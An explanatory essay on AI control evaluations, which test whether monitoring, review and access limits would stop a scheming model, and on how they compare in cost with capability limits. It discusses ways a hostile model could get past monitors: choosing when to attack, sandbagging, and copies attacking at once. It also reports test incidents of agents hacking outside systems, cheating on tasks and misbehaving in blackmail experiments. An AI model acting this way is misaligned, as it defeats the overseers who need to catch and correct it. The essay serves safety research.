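# Control evaluations as a basis for AI safety criteria, and their cost compared with capability limits

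## Background: three kinds of safety evidence and the price of safety

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which a developer surrounds a model with safety measures, such as monitoring, restricted access and human review, meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. A control evaluation tests whether the measures would prevent that harm. *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), an interview with two of the idea's originators, describes the most extreme version of the goal as AI systems that could not take over the world even if they tried.

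The idea of control evaluations comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that tested it on simple programming tasks in a 2023 paper. Redwood's 2024 *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argued that AI companies should hold their powerful models to a standard of control. Some researchers now want passing a control evaluation to be the main condition for using powerful models. They expect a pass to be easier to judge than a model's motives, and the requirement to be less burdensome than limiting models' capabilities or keeping AI out of AI research.

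### Why plan for a hostile model

Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others rather than programming its aims directly, so the resulting aims may differ from the ones they intended. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) call a model misaligned when its goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what humans intended. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They point out that misalignment can be an accident of training or the work of a malicious insider. They also note that "humans" can mean the developer or the customer, so a model that follows its developer's rules might still work against a government agency that has bought it.

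Much misalignment is easy to see. If a chatbot flatters its users, somebody notices and the developer retrains it. But a scheming model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Redwood Research explains that such a model would hide its misalignment and sabotage the experiments meant to reveal it, so the usual cycle of testing and repair stops working. An honest model would behave well under test, but so would a schemer that recognised the test. In 2024, Redwood Research knew of only one way to rule out scheming with confidence without a research breakthrough, which was to show that a model was too weak to scheme.

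How likely models are to scheme is still an open question. Researchers have seen scheming in controlled experiments, mostly after giving the model a misaligned goal. Pistillo and Stix also cite preliminary evidence from models given no such goal. In 2025, they thought scheming by models of that time might not pose an imminent danger.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described agents that took unsanctioned action against real people without being instructed to, though investigators found no harm. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports two interpretations. Melanie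 Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks the agents did what people had asked of them, while Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research sees the recurrence across developers as a sign of a persistent problem.

A developer can want a fallback without knowing how common scheming will be. Redwood Research compares the situation to corporate security. A company that takes security seriously cannot rule out that an employee is secretly working for a competitor or a foreign government, so it limits what any one employee could do and checks the sensitive steps. The analogy is good but weakens with scale. A company assumes a few bad employees among many loyal ones, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and if one copy schemes, the others probably do too. Redwood Research accepts this, and its essay lists the combined power of many AIs and their ability to collude among the main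 reasons to expect control to be hard.

### What it can do, what it tends to do, and whether the measures hold

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its billing software by reading bug reports, rewriting code, running the tests and submitting changes for release. The company would first want to know what the agent can do, what it tends to do, and what would happen if it turned hostile. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the literature on AI safety testing, sorts evaluations along these lines.

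A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. For the billing agent, it might test whether the agent could write a flaw that an experienced programmer would overlook, or get from the code to the customers' card numbers. Evaluators looking for danger push performance as high as they can, with extra tools, many attempts and sometimes additional training, because they want an upper bound. They never quite get one, because success proves the agent has the ability but failure has several possible explanations. The agent may lack the ability, the evaluators may have missed the right way to draw it out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Grey and Segerie mention a test of AI research skill in which an agent cheated on a task instead of solving it, so nobody could tell from that run whether it was able to do the work.

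An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, and evaluators use the results as evidence about its aims. (Grey and Segerie call this a "propensity evaluation".) Here the company would watch the billing agent at ordinary work and also give it chances to misbehave. For example, it could check whether the agent responds to a repeatedly failing software test by finding the fault or by quietly deleting the test. It could also check whether the agent reports, ignores or uses a password that somebody has left in a log file.

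Such results are hard to interpret even when no one suspects deceit, because they reflect both a model's tendencies and its abilities. A truthfulness score, for example, can rise because the model became more honest or merely because it learned more facts. Deceit makes the results even harder to interpret, because a competent scheming model would also report the password.

A control evaluation assumes that the AI has harmful aims rather than testing whether it does. The company supposes that the agent wants to plant a flaw in the billing code, and evaluators test whether the reviewers, the automated monitor and the access limits would stop it in time. Usually the test team instructs the model itself to act as a stand-in attacker. Grey and Segerie say the evaluation should combine maximum capability with the worst propensities. Control evaluations cover only attacks by the AI itself. A criminal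 who tricks the billing agent into leaking data is also a real danger, but that is misuse and requires different tests. AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident, concluding that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit and that containment should not depend on the model's good behaviour.

A control evaluation therefore partly measures the company itself. If the same agent were deployed at two firms, one with careful code review and one where a tired engineer approves every change, its capability and alignment scores would be the same at both, but its control result could be a pass at the first and a failure at the second.

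The categories overlap. Redwood Research treats the ordinary test for dangerous capabilities as a special case of a control evaluation, one where the developer has no safety measures. If the billing agent cannot do serious damage even with nobody watching, it passes any control evaluation. The reason for a pass therefore matters. Grey and Segerie distinguish a model that can't yet carry out an attack from one that tries and gets caught. Inability is reassuring for now, and they suggest it may justify lighter monitoring, but it lasts only until a stronger model takes over the job. Catching real attempts at least shows that the monitor works against an attacker of known strength.

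### Safety cases, criteria and residual risk

To get from these results to a decision, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stating the use matters because it helps make the claim specific enough to argue about. "The billing agent is safe" is too vague, but a critic can challenge each part of the claim that "over the next six months, with these measures in place, the agent is very unlikely to cause a serious loss of customer data."

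What such a claim concerns is residual risk, the chance of serious harm that remains with the safety measures in place. Pistillo and Stix would have developers argue that two probabilities are low: that the model is misaligned, and that it causes harm if it is. For scheming, the two multiply:

chance of harm from scheming = (chance that the model schemes) × (chance of harm if it does)

As a made-up example, if the billing agent has a one in ten chance of being a schemer, and a schemer would have a one in twenty chance of causing serious harm despite the control measures, the residual risk from scheming is one in 200. Alignment work lowers the first probability, and control work lowers the second. A company that doesn't trust its estimate of the agent's motives can assume the agent is a schemer. The estimated risk is then one in twenty, which gives the company a strong reason to improve its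 monitoring.

Pistillo and Stix compare control measures to a second parachute, a backup in case the tests for scheming fail. The comparison is apt, but we shouldn't assume that the two safeguards fail independently. A model skilled enough to fool the alignment tests is probably also better than average at fooling a monitor, so the second number has to be the chance of harm from a schemer that can pass those tests.

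A safety criterion is a condition that a developer must meet before it may train, use or release a model. It sets the standard that the argument in a safety case must meet. One criterion might forbid the billing agent altogether if it scores above some level at finding security holes. Another might allow any agent, as long as a stand-in attacker gets past the safety measures in no more than a fixed share of attempts.

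Pistillo and Stix, who were advising the US Department of War and the intelligence agencies, want officials to set acceptable failure rates before testing begins. This prevents an agency from seeing a disappointing result and then deciding it is acceptable. For some uses, such as warfighting, they think the right rate could be zero. They concede that scientists cannot yet set an exact threshold for scheming, and they recommend failure rates mainly for identifying what is clearly intolerable. A test failure rate does not directly measure residual risk in the world, so estimating that risk from it requires further argument.

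### The safety tax

The safety tax is the share of useful output, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Every measure around the billing agent adds to this tax. If a programmer must read each change, a repair that took the agent four minutes may wait until the next morning. The monitor uses computing power. An agent locked out of the live database cannot fix the bugs that only show up there.

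The term "safety tax" grew out of an older one, "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces "alignment tax" to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's sources for the term include a 2017 text by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. The term originally meant what developers give up by building an aligned model instead of an unaligned one, and markovial and Dakara stress that this includes developer time, computing power and performance as well as money. They describe a range from no tax, where nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned model, to the maximum tax, where aligning the system would eliminate all of its performance. "Safety tax" is often used as a synonym, but its broader sense is more useful for discussing control, because control measures cost money without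 changing the model's aims.

Competition makes a safety tax dangerous. Suppose two firms sell equally good agents for maintaining software, and proper review would reduce either firm's output by a fifth. Customers would notice the slower product at once, but they could not see that it was less likely to cause a rare disaster, and part of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who bought neither product. A firm that adopted review alone would lose sales, and with them the money to train its next model, while its rival's agents kept running without review. Both firms might prefer that both adopt review, but neither has much reason to go first.

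In Christiano's framework, as the EA Forum summarises it, one response to this is to get actors to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and the other is to reduce the tax. A legal safety criterion is a form of coordination because it imposes the same tax on every firm it covers. The size of the tax still matters, because the more a rule costs, the more a firm gains by evading it, lobbying against it or moving somewhere it does not apply.

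### Two families of rule

One family of rules requires safety measures to pass a test. A company may build and use a model of any capability if it can show that its measures would hold against that model. Redwood Research proposed a voluntary version, in which companies would commit to high-quality control evaluations, perhaps run by an outside evaluator, and to reaching a sufficient level of safety on them. The measures impose a safety tax on each use of the model.

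The other family of rules restricts capability itself, or AI's role in increasing it. A capability limit forbids building or using models above a stated level of ability. A deployment lag makes a company wait a set time after training a model before using it for AI research. A research compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company can spend on making models more capable. All three are tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models. Their main drawback is that people lose some benefits of those models or wait longer for them.

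A control rule would let the company use the strongest agent available for the billing software if the company's review and monitoring were good enough. A capability limit could rule out that agent no matter how good the monitoring was. A deployment lag would let the agent start on the billing software the day its training ended, but its developer would have to wait before using it to help develop its successor. A research compute cap would limit only how much computing the developer could use to develop that successor, so the billing work would be unaffected.

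AI research gets this special treatment because developers use their own models inside the company, often before release, a practice called internal deployment. Sabotage of billing software harms one firm and its customers, but sabotage of AI research could carry over into the next model and everything built on it. AI research may also be where the strongest models are most valuable, and Redwood Research's hope for control depends on using early powerful models to speed up safety research.

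A government could adopt both kinds of rules. Redwood Research expects control to fail once the most capable models get too far ahead of the people and weaker AIs that a company trusts to watch them. A limit on capability would slow the growth of that lead.

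## What a control evaluation tests and what it measures

A rule based on control evaluations needs a test that a company can fail. In the basic version, a test team tells a capable model to cause some harm while doing ordinary work, and counts how often the model succeeds. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, someone who co-wrote a long technical paper on such tests reports finding them far more complicated than expected.

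### The harm and the deployment

The team first decides which harm the measures must prevent, and it has to be specific enough that someone can tell at the end of a trial whether it happened. For the agent that maintains billing software, the harm could be "customers' card numbers leave the company", whereas "the agent does something bad" would be too vague. To avoid risking real card numbers, the team plants fake ones and treats their loss as a substitute for the real harm. The fake numbers have to be about as hard to reach as the real ones, and deciding whether they are takes judgement.

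Next the team describes the deployment: what work the agent does, which systems it can reach, how many tasks it handles and for how long. It also lists the safety measures, including what the monitor sees, how many changes a human reviewer can read in a day, and who can shut the agent down. The result applies only to the deployment as described. If the company later connects the billing agent to the payroll system, it needs to run a new test.

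The team then needs tasks. UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena* describes a software library for these experiments. Each test setting in the library combines legitimate "main tasks" with harmful "side tasks". In one setting, the main task is to update cloud servers' configuration and the side task is to weaken their security. The setting includes ways to score both.

A good test needs a suitable pair of tasks. UK AISI, in the research agenda of its Alignment Project, wants main tasks that the strongest models do reasonably well and weaker models do much worse. Otherwise the defenders could get a perfect safety score by giving all the work to a weak model they trust, and the test wouldn't show whether the strong one is safe to use. The side task should also need no tools beyond those for the main task. If the attacker had to open a program that billing work never requires, the defenders could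 catch it just by flagging any use of that program.

### Defenders and attackers

One group, the blue team, designs the safety measures, and a separate group, the red team, tries to defeat them. Grey and Segerie explain that this division replaces the abstract question of whether the AI would be safe if it were scheming with one that people can test, which is whether the red team can build a model that gets past the measures. People who built a monitor tend to test it on exactly what they designed it to catch, and they would like it to pass. The red team succeeds when it finds something the builders overlooked.

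The red team instructs the stand-in attacker, and sometimes trains it further, to pursue the harm while appearing to do its job. The stand-in replaces the billing agent in the trials, and the rest of the setup stays the same.

The company also tells the red team how the measures work, because a real schemer could spend months inside the company's systems and might come across the code that runs the monitor. The company cannot be sure what the model has learned, so it cautiously assumes that the model knows everything about the measures.

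Full knowledge also helps make up for any ways the red team is less capable than the model it imitates. Grey and Segerie list two further advantages. The red team can spend weeks or months on a plan that a deployed model would have to devise while working. It can also learn from failed attempts, whereas a company would probably shut down a model after catching it once. They think these advantages let even human attackers set a likely upper bound on what a scheming model could do.

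As a result, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. If well-informed attackers with many retries cannot cause the harm, a less informed model probably cannot either. If they do cause it, they may have succeeded partly because of help that a real schemer would not have.

The defenders have to settle on their measures before the attack starts. If they patch the hole after a successful attack and run the same attack again, they show only that they can stop an attack they have already seen. A fair second test needs new attacks.

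### The trials

In each trial, the team gives the stand-in attacker an ordinary task and a harmful goal, with the safety measures running. The team repeats this over many tasks. It also runs the model under the same measures on ordinary tasks with no harmful goal, to learn how the measures affect honest work.

The stand-in attacker may know that it is being tested. In an alignment evaluation, that knowledge can ruin the result. A researcher commenting on *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* found that leading models are good at recognising alignment tests, however realistic the tester tries to make them. The researcher also cited an Anthropic blackmail experiment in which models misbehaved much less when they mentioned being in a test. A control evaluation avoids this problem because the team openly tells the model to attack and tests only how well it can.

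The team also needs a way to tell what happened in a trial, even when the measures detected nothing. The team can't rely on the monitor for this, since the monitor's mistakes are what it wants to count. With planted card numbers, the team can check whether the numbers left the system.

A model instructed to attack is dangerous in itself, and Grey and Segerie warn that training one to hide its intent adds to the danger. Evaluators may also want to relax some of the control measures to see how far an attack would get. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) requires an outer containment boundary that still prevents harm beyond the test when the inner controls are relaxed. Simulated copies can stand in for outside systems, so that the model can interact with them without harming anyone outside the test. Evaluators need to plan this containment from the start, because in the incidents of 2026 models under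 test broke into other organisations' systems.

### Scoring: an invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a company runs 500 trials in which a stand-in attacker tries to get the planted card numbers out of the billing system. The safety measures stop 470 attempts. Another 20 fail because the attacker makes a mistake or gives up before any measure takes effect. The remaining 10 succeed. Separately, the model does 5,000 ordinary tasks with no harmful goal, and the monitor wrongly flags 25 of them.

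| What the team counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 10 of 500 | 2% |
| Attacks that the measures stop | 470 of 500 | 94% |
| Attacks that fail unaided | 20 of 500 | 4% |
| Ordinary tasks that the monitor wrongly flags | 25 of 5,000 | 0.5% |

The main result is the share of trials in which the harm succeeds. Grey and Segerie describe the output of a control evaluation as the probability that a model would succeed in causing harm if it tried its hardest. A developer could then set a limit on that probability. Grey and Segerie give the example of a chance of data theft below 0.1% over the life of the deployment. The invented 2% cannot yet be compared with such a limit because it is a rate per attempt, and the company would still have to allow for repeated attempts and for the uncertainty in a sample of 500.

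The share of attacks that the measures stopped is a separate number, because it excludes the 20 attacks that failed on their own. The measures stopped 470 of the remaining 480, or just under 98%. Even this figure may overstate their effect, since some of the 470 might also have failed without intervention.

The team can find out how much the measures help by running the attacks again, safely contained, with the measures switched off. If 300 of 500 succeed, the measures have cut the success rate from 60% to 2%. If only 15 succeed, they have cut it from 3% to 2%, and the company is relying mostly on the attacker's incompetence.

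An attack counts as stopped only if a person or system stops it in time. If the alarm sounds after the card numbers have been sent out, the attack has succeeded. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together the safeguards of a generic AI company from public documents. Among other things, they questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with how fast agents act.

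The false alarm rate matters because a monitor that flagged everything would stop every attack. Defenders can usually make a monitor more sensitive, so that it catches more attacks but also flags more honest work. A 94% stop rate therefore means little unless the team reports the false alarm rate at the same sensitivity. The 0.5% is the share of honest tasks that raise an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false, which would be 100% if the deployed agent never attacked.

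Finally, the team calculates how much useful work the agent still does with the control measures on. Suppose the honest agent completes 4,000 of the 5,000 tasks correctly with the measures off and 3,900 with them on. It then still does 97.5% as much useful work. False alarms could account for at most 25 of the 100 lost tasks, so most of the loss must have another cause, such as restricted access. Grey and Segerie describe research that plots safety against usefulness to find where a small gain in safety starts to mean a large loss of useful work. In their example, raising the share of actions that humans audit from 0.1% to 1% may add very little safety while significantly raising costs.

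### What developers should report

A success rate alone omits much of what a reader needs to judge it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for companies that must report on the risks of internal deployment. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Control evaluations belong under opportunity, which covers what the safeguards still allow the model to do.

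Delaney and colleagues want developers to report what happens when models explicitly try to defeat the full set of safety measures. Testing each measure alone is not enough. If a monitor and a reviewer each miss one attack in ten, both miss the same attack one time in a hundred only if their mistakes are unrelated. An attack that looks innocent enough to get past one may well get past the other.

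If the monitor is an AI, developers should report what share of known bad behaviour it flags and how often it raises false alarms. The guide also recommends training some models to be misaligned on purpose and checking whether the measures detect them. A technical annex should give the prompts, the tools around the model and the scoring criteria, to help others reproduce the test. The report should also include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion.

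Pistillo and Stix, writing about national security, want evidence that the red team was at least as good at defeating the measures as a misaligned model could be, and that the measures are likely to do no worse in real use than they did in the test. They also want agencies to write down beforehand how much access, time and money the testers need and how many tests they will run. Their sample clause for a test plan has blanks for the hours of attack and the attackers' experience, which both affect how worrying a result is. Ten successes in 500 trials would be alarming if novices achieved them in an afternoon, but much less so if specialists needed three months.

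Delaney and colleagues call the rate at which models get past the controls a direct measure of how much real opportunity remains. That is true for the attacker, harms and conditions in the test. But the company wants to know about the model it deploys in its own systems, and the result can be misleading if the attacker, harms or conditions there are different.

### A stand-in weaker than the real model

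If the deployed model could attack better than the stand-in did, the true success rate is higher than 2%. Pistillo and Stix suggest checking for abilities that might give a real schemer an advantage over the red team. These include reasoning in language that people cannot follow, coordinating with other models, and pursuing the same goal across different situations. A capability evaluation can test for these abilities.

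The stand-in may also hold back on purpose. A scheming model has a good reason to attack weakly, even when told to attack, because the measures would then look adequate and the company would deploy it with those measures in place.

Testers may not notice when a model deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, training some to underperform on tests and using the others as decoys. A second team tried to identify which were which and got four of the five wrong in the first phase. The result shows that a company should not count on detecting underperformance, though it does not show how often a model would underperform without being trained to.

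Training the stand-in model with rewards for successful attacks, rather than only instructing it to attack, should make it harder for the model to hold back. But this is only a partial solution, because training cannot reward an attack the model never tries.

A test result goes out of date even if the stand-in made an honest effort. A company may keep training its model after the test, and Grey and Segerie point out that the earlier result may not carry over if the model gains new kinds of ability. They also think the whole method stops working once models can devise attacks that people cannot understand even after long analysis. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from opportunity to become much harder to sustain once models exceed human ability in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity, because such models may find weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them. The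 red team's extra time and knowledge can make up for some difference in skill, but nobody has shown how much.

### Harms that nobody listed

A team scores only the harms on its list. If the list for the billing agent includes the theft of card numbers but not the falsifying of invoices, the red team has no reason to try falsifying invoices, and the 2% doesn't measure that risk. Redwood Research adds that the test tasks also have to suit the attack. A team worried about a certain type of file needs tasks that involve that type of file. So if nobody thinks of a harm, the test probably has no attacker who tries it and no task where it could happen.

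According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius applied STPA, a systematic method that engineers use in aviation and other dangerous industries, to a scenario from a published sketch of a control safety case. In the scenario, an agent does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code.

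The method begins with a map of every person, program and model that gives or carries out commands. The analyst then asks how each command could cause harm if it is missing, wrong or badly timed, or if it lasts for too long or too short a time. The dangers identified this way included staff shutting the system down too late after an attempted leak and a human auditor judging malicious work trustworthy.

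Both are failures by people, and a red team that concentrates on the automated monitor might never test for them. Mylius concludes that the method finds causes of harm that a less structured search may miss. But he started from an existing list of hazards and analyzed one of them in detail, so his study is better evidence that the method finds overlooked causes than that it finds overlooked harms. The results also depend on who applies the method. Carlucci and colleagues, who used it and two related methods, expect that different analysts would plausibly identify different hazards.

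Harm that builds up slowly is especially easy to leave out of a control evaluation. In the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, code review checks each change separately, and public documents identify no one who monitors their combined effect. A trial that lasts for one task also can't show how harm accumulates across tasks. The Redwood Research author worries that test tasks could prove useless because models would pursue strategies over periods too long to simulate. The author once thought of a control evaluation as a way to turn a red team and some computing power into a reliable bound on risk, but no longer does.

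### Test conditions unlike real use

Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* warns that control evaluations are useful only if their lessons transfer to real deployments. Testers usually work in a purpose-built environment, because releasing a hostile model into the live billing system could cause the harm they want to prevent. But an attacker's opportunities and the evidence available to a monitor both depend on a deployment's particular code, services and tasks, as Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) explain in *Simulated Control Evaluations*.

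They add that even an accurate average can mislead, because a real attacker can choose when to attack. Suppose all ten successes in the invented example came from the 50 trials that involved a database upgrade. The success rate is still 2% overall, but it is 20% for upgrades, and a patient attacker would wait for one. Redwood Research's work of October 2026 suggests that tests modelled on a specific deployment can predict the performance of its safety measures more accurately than tests in a separate setting can.

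People also behave differently under test. A reviewer who knows a trial is under way reads carefully, but may approve changes at a glance after six months and several thousand harmless ones. Carlucci and colleagues argue that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually make safeguards less well calibrated and less independent of one another. Their analysis is based on public documents about a generic company, so it describes how this could happen but does not measure how often it does. Still, a company could pass an evaluation and have much weaker safeguards months later without anyone deciding to change them.

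Pistillo and Stix propose narrowing the gap in stages. Agencies would first run the tests in the laboratory and then repeat them in realistic conditions, starting with unclassified information and low-stakes work such as document automation. If a model did something worrying, the agencies would return it to the laboratory for closer study.

*blind deep deployment evals for control and sabotage* (2026) proposes another approach, in which outsiders would write the specification of a test and the company would fill in its real deployment and safety measures without having to reveal them. An AI agent would then build the test, though according to the proposal, the coding agents of May 2026 would probably need help to do this correctly.

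Two outsiders, one from Redwood Research and one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks stress-testing the monitoring that OpenAI uses on its internal agents, according to Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. Their high level of access let them examine the system that OpenAI actually runs.

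## From test results to a claim about risk

Ten successful attacks in 500 trials are not enough to decide whether a company may deploy its billing agent. The company also needs a claim about the deployment itself, such as "the chance that this agent steals the card numbers in the next six months is below 1%", and an argument that uses the trial results to support that claim.

In January 2025, researchers from UK AISI and Redwood Research published a sketch of such an argument, which they called a control safety case. Korbak, the lead author, explained it that March in a talk, *AI Control Safety Cases* (Korbak, 2025). His example is an agent that writes software inside an AI company, has internet access and might leak the company's secrets. The developer wants to claim that, with its control measures in place, the probability of a leak is at most 1%.

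Korbak's argument requires that 1% is an acceptable risk and that the probability estimated from the test is an upper bound on the real one. Whether it is an upper bound depends on three further things: the company has to deploy the measures it tested, the red team has to be as effective as a real schemer, and the developer has to scale the results up cautiously to the full deployment. The sketch also takes for granted which harm to study. Put together, the case has four premises:

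1. The listed harms are the ones that matter.
2. The stand-in attacker is at least as able to cause them as the real model.
3. The test conditions match the conditions of use.
4. The measured rate, scaled up to the whole deployment, is low enough.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so doubts about them add up. A company that is 95% sure of each premise might be only 80% sure that they all hold, which is a poor basis for a claim about a 1% risk.

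### What evidence each premise needs

To justify its list of harms, the company needs a documented search for hazards, like the one Mylius carried out on the scenario from this sketch. People who had no part in drawing up the list should review it. The company also needs a separate result for each harm, and the upper limits on the harms' probabilities add up. If it shows that each of five harms has a chance below 1%, it has shown only that the chance of at least one is below 5%.

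It is harder to show that the stand-in is as capable as the real model, because capability evaluations cannot set a firm upper limit on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

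A control evaluation does not need an absolute upper limit, because the red team, with its inside knowledge and long preparation, only has to do at least as well as the deployed model would. The company can gather some evidence on whether it does by using a positive control. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this term for running the test procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and recording how often the procedure brings it out. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting rate. A company could adapt the idea by leaving a known hole in a copy of its defences and checking whether the red team finds it.

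Korbak would match the red team's powers to the model's abilities. For weak models, the red team could only write instructions for the stand-in. For stronger ones, it could also retrain the stand-in to attack. He wants the red team to be only slightly stronger than the model it imitates, because a developer that prepares for an attacker far more capable than its model will spend money on control measures it does not need and may decide not to deploy them.

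Like Grey and Segerie, Korbak doubts that the method can work for models far beyond human ability, at least without a research breakthrough. He adds that an AI helping the red team might withhold some attacks. He agreed with an audience member that, because AI abilities are uneven, a red team might start missing attacks well before models surpass people in general. He said the red team's search for strategies should be more or less exhaustive, which is a demanding standard.

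Trials cannot show that test conditions match deployment conditions, because every trial takes place under test conditions. Kaur's mathematical explanation is that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless something links the two sets of conditions, since all the harm could arise in situations that the test almost never samples.

The company has to supply that link from other evidence. It can keep records showing that it runs the same version of the monitor that it tested, compare the agent's real tasks with the test tasks, and repeat the evaluation when either changes. It also has to keep the measures running. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can exclude an adversary that behaves normally until approval and attacks afterwards. A control case is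 less exposed to this problem than an alignment test, because the stand-in does attack during the trials, but it loses this advantage if the company relaxes its monitoring after approval.

### What a sample of trials can show

The success rate measured in a sample of 500 attacks could be too low by chance. The usual way to allow for this is to use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the true success rate at which a sample would have as few successes as observed, or fewer, only 5% of the time. If 10 of the 500 attacks succeed, the bound is about 3.4%, so a cautious company would use 3.4% in its calculations instead of the measured 2%.

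A test with no successes at all also leaves a positive bound. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failed attacks in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The same formula works for other confidence levels with a different number in place of 0.05, as in *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of trained control systems. Under the rule of three, 300 trials without a successful attack show only that the rate is probably below 1%. If the attacker succeeds just once, the company needs 473 trials to support the same claim.

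The number of trials needed grows quickly for rarer events. By Kaur's figures, a company needs about 3,000 clean trials to support a limit of 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. In an ordinary safety test, researchers also have to wait for the model to misbehave, which may happen very rarely. Every trial in a control evaluation contains an attack, so a few hundred trials can provide more information than they would in an ordinary test, although they measure the chance of harm given an attack.

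The 95% level is a convention, and a regulator could demand stronger evidence. Kaur derives the amount of evidence required from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, and regards approving the worse system as a hundred times as bad as delaying the better one. That regulator would need 915 clean trials before approving.

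All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Testers often make many trials from one template, changing only the details, and an attack that fails on one version will probably fail on the others. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Three hundred clean trials then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a model of the dependence itself for an exact bound.

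Red teams create a less obvious kind of dependence. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each informed by the last, as a single trial, because a second expert starting afresh might have taken a completely different route. If a red team found five ways to attack the billing system and tried each a hundred times, the company would know fairly precisely how well those five work, but it would have no statistical bound on how well a sixth might work. More trials reduce sampling uncertainty, but only a better search for attacks reduces uncertainty about what the red team missed, which may well be the larger of the two in a control case.

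### Repeated attempts and the response to detection

The company still has to get from a rate per attempt to a risk for the whole deployment. If nothing changes after a failed attack, a schemer can simply try again. With a 2% chance each time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

With the cautious figure of 3.4%, the probability of the theft is about 82%, so a monitor that stops nearly every attack would probably still fail to prevent it.

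Now suppose that the company shuts the agent down the first time it detects an attack. In the 500 trials, 2% of attacks succeeded, the measures stopped 94%, and 4% failed unaided. An attack that fails unaided leads to another attempt, so only the other two outcomes matter. If every stopped attack counts as a detection, the chance that a success comes before the first detection is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.94), or about 2%.

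The schemer will almost certainly be caught after one or two attempts, so the number it would otherwise make no longer matters much.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* recommends counting a detection as a win for this reason. The schemer, like the company, gets few chances. The article also warns that attempts can fail without anyone noticing. An access limit may stop the agent from opening a database but alert nobody, or a reviewer may ask for a suspicious change to be rewritten and not investigate further. In the invented example, if staff recognise only half of the stopped attempts as attacks, the schemer's chance of success doubles to about 4%.

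Timing also matters, because if ten copies of the agent attack at the same moment, the company cannot use the first detection to prevent the other nine attacks.

| What happens | Chance that at least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| The agent makes 50 attempts and nothing follows detection | 64% |
| Ten copies attack at once, before anyone can react | 18% |
| The first detection ends the deployment, but staff recognise only half of the stopped attempts | 4% |
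| The first detection ends the deployment, and staff recognise every stopped attempt | 2% |

How the company responds to detection also determines how much testing it needs. If it does not respond, keeping the total risk below Korbak's 1% over 50 attempts would require showing a success rate of no more than 0.02% per attempt, which takes nearly 15,000 clean trials. If the first detection ends the deployment and staff recognise nearly every attack, the company would need only a little over 300.

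The 2% figure therefore depends as much on whether the company would really stop as on how the monitor performs. Redwood Research expects many people to oppose a shutdown when the time comes, and notes that customers may have contracts that penalise the company for interrupting the service. It suggests committing to the shutdown in advance and writing an exception into those contracts. A safety case that relies on the 2% figure should include evidence of steps like these.

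Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers developers that keep using a model after catching it attempting an attack. Some might do so recklessly, but a responsible developer might also judge that it needed the model to reduce the danger from other companies' AIs. The chance of staying safe is then the chance of catching the first attack before it does harm, multiplied by the chance of catching the second, and so on. Each detection can help the developer improve its measures, so the later chances should be higher. With made-up chances of 98%, 99% and 99.5% for three attacks, the chance of staying safe throughout is 96.5%.

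The article guesses that continuing to deploy the model after first detecting scheming would add one to five times the risk the developer had already taken. Nobody has studied this situation in practice, and the article calls deploying a known schemer highly risky. For a formal safety case, it describes a simpler arrangement. The developer promises to stop if it finds strong evidence of scheming, and must make a new case that accounts for that evidence before starting again.

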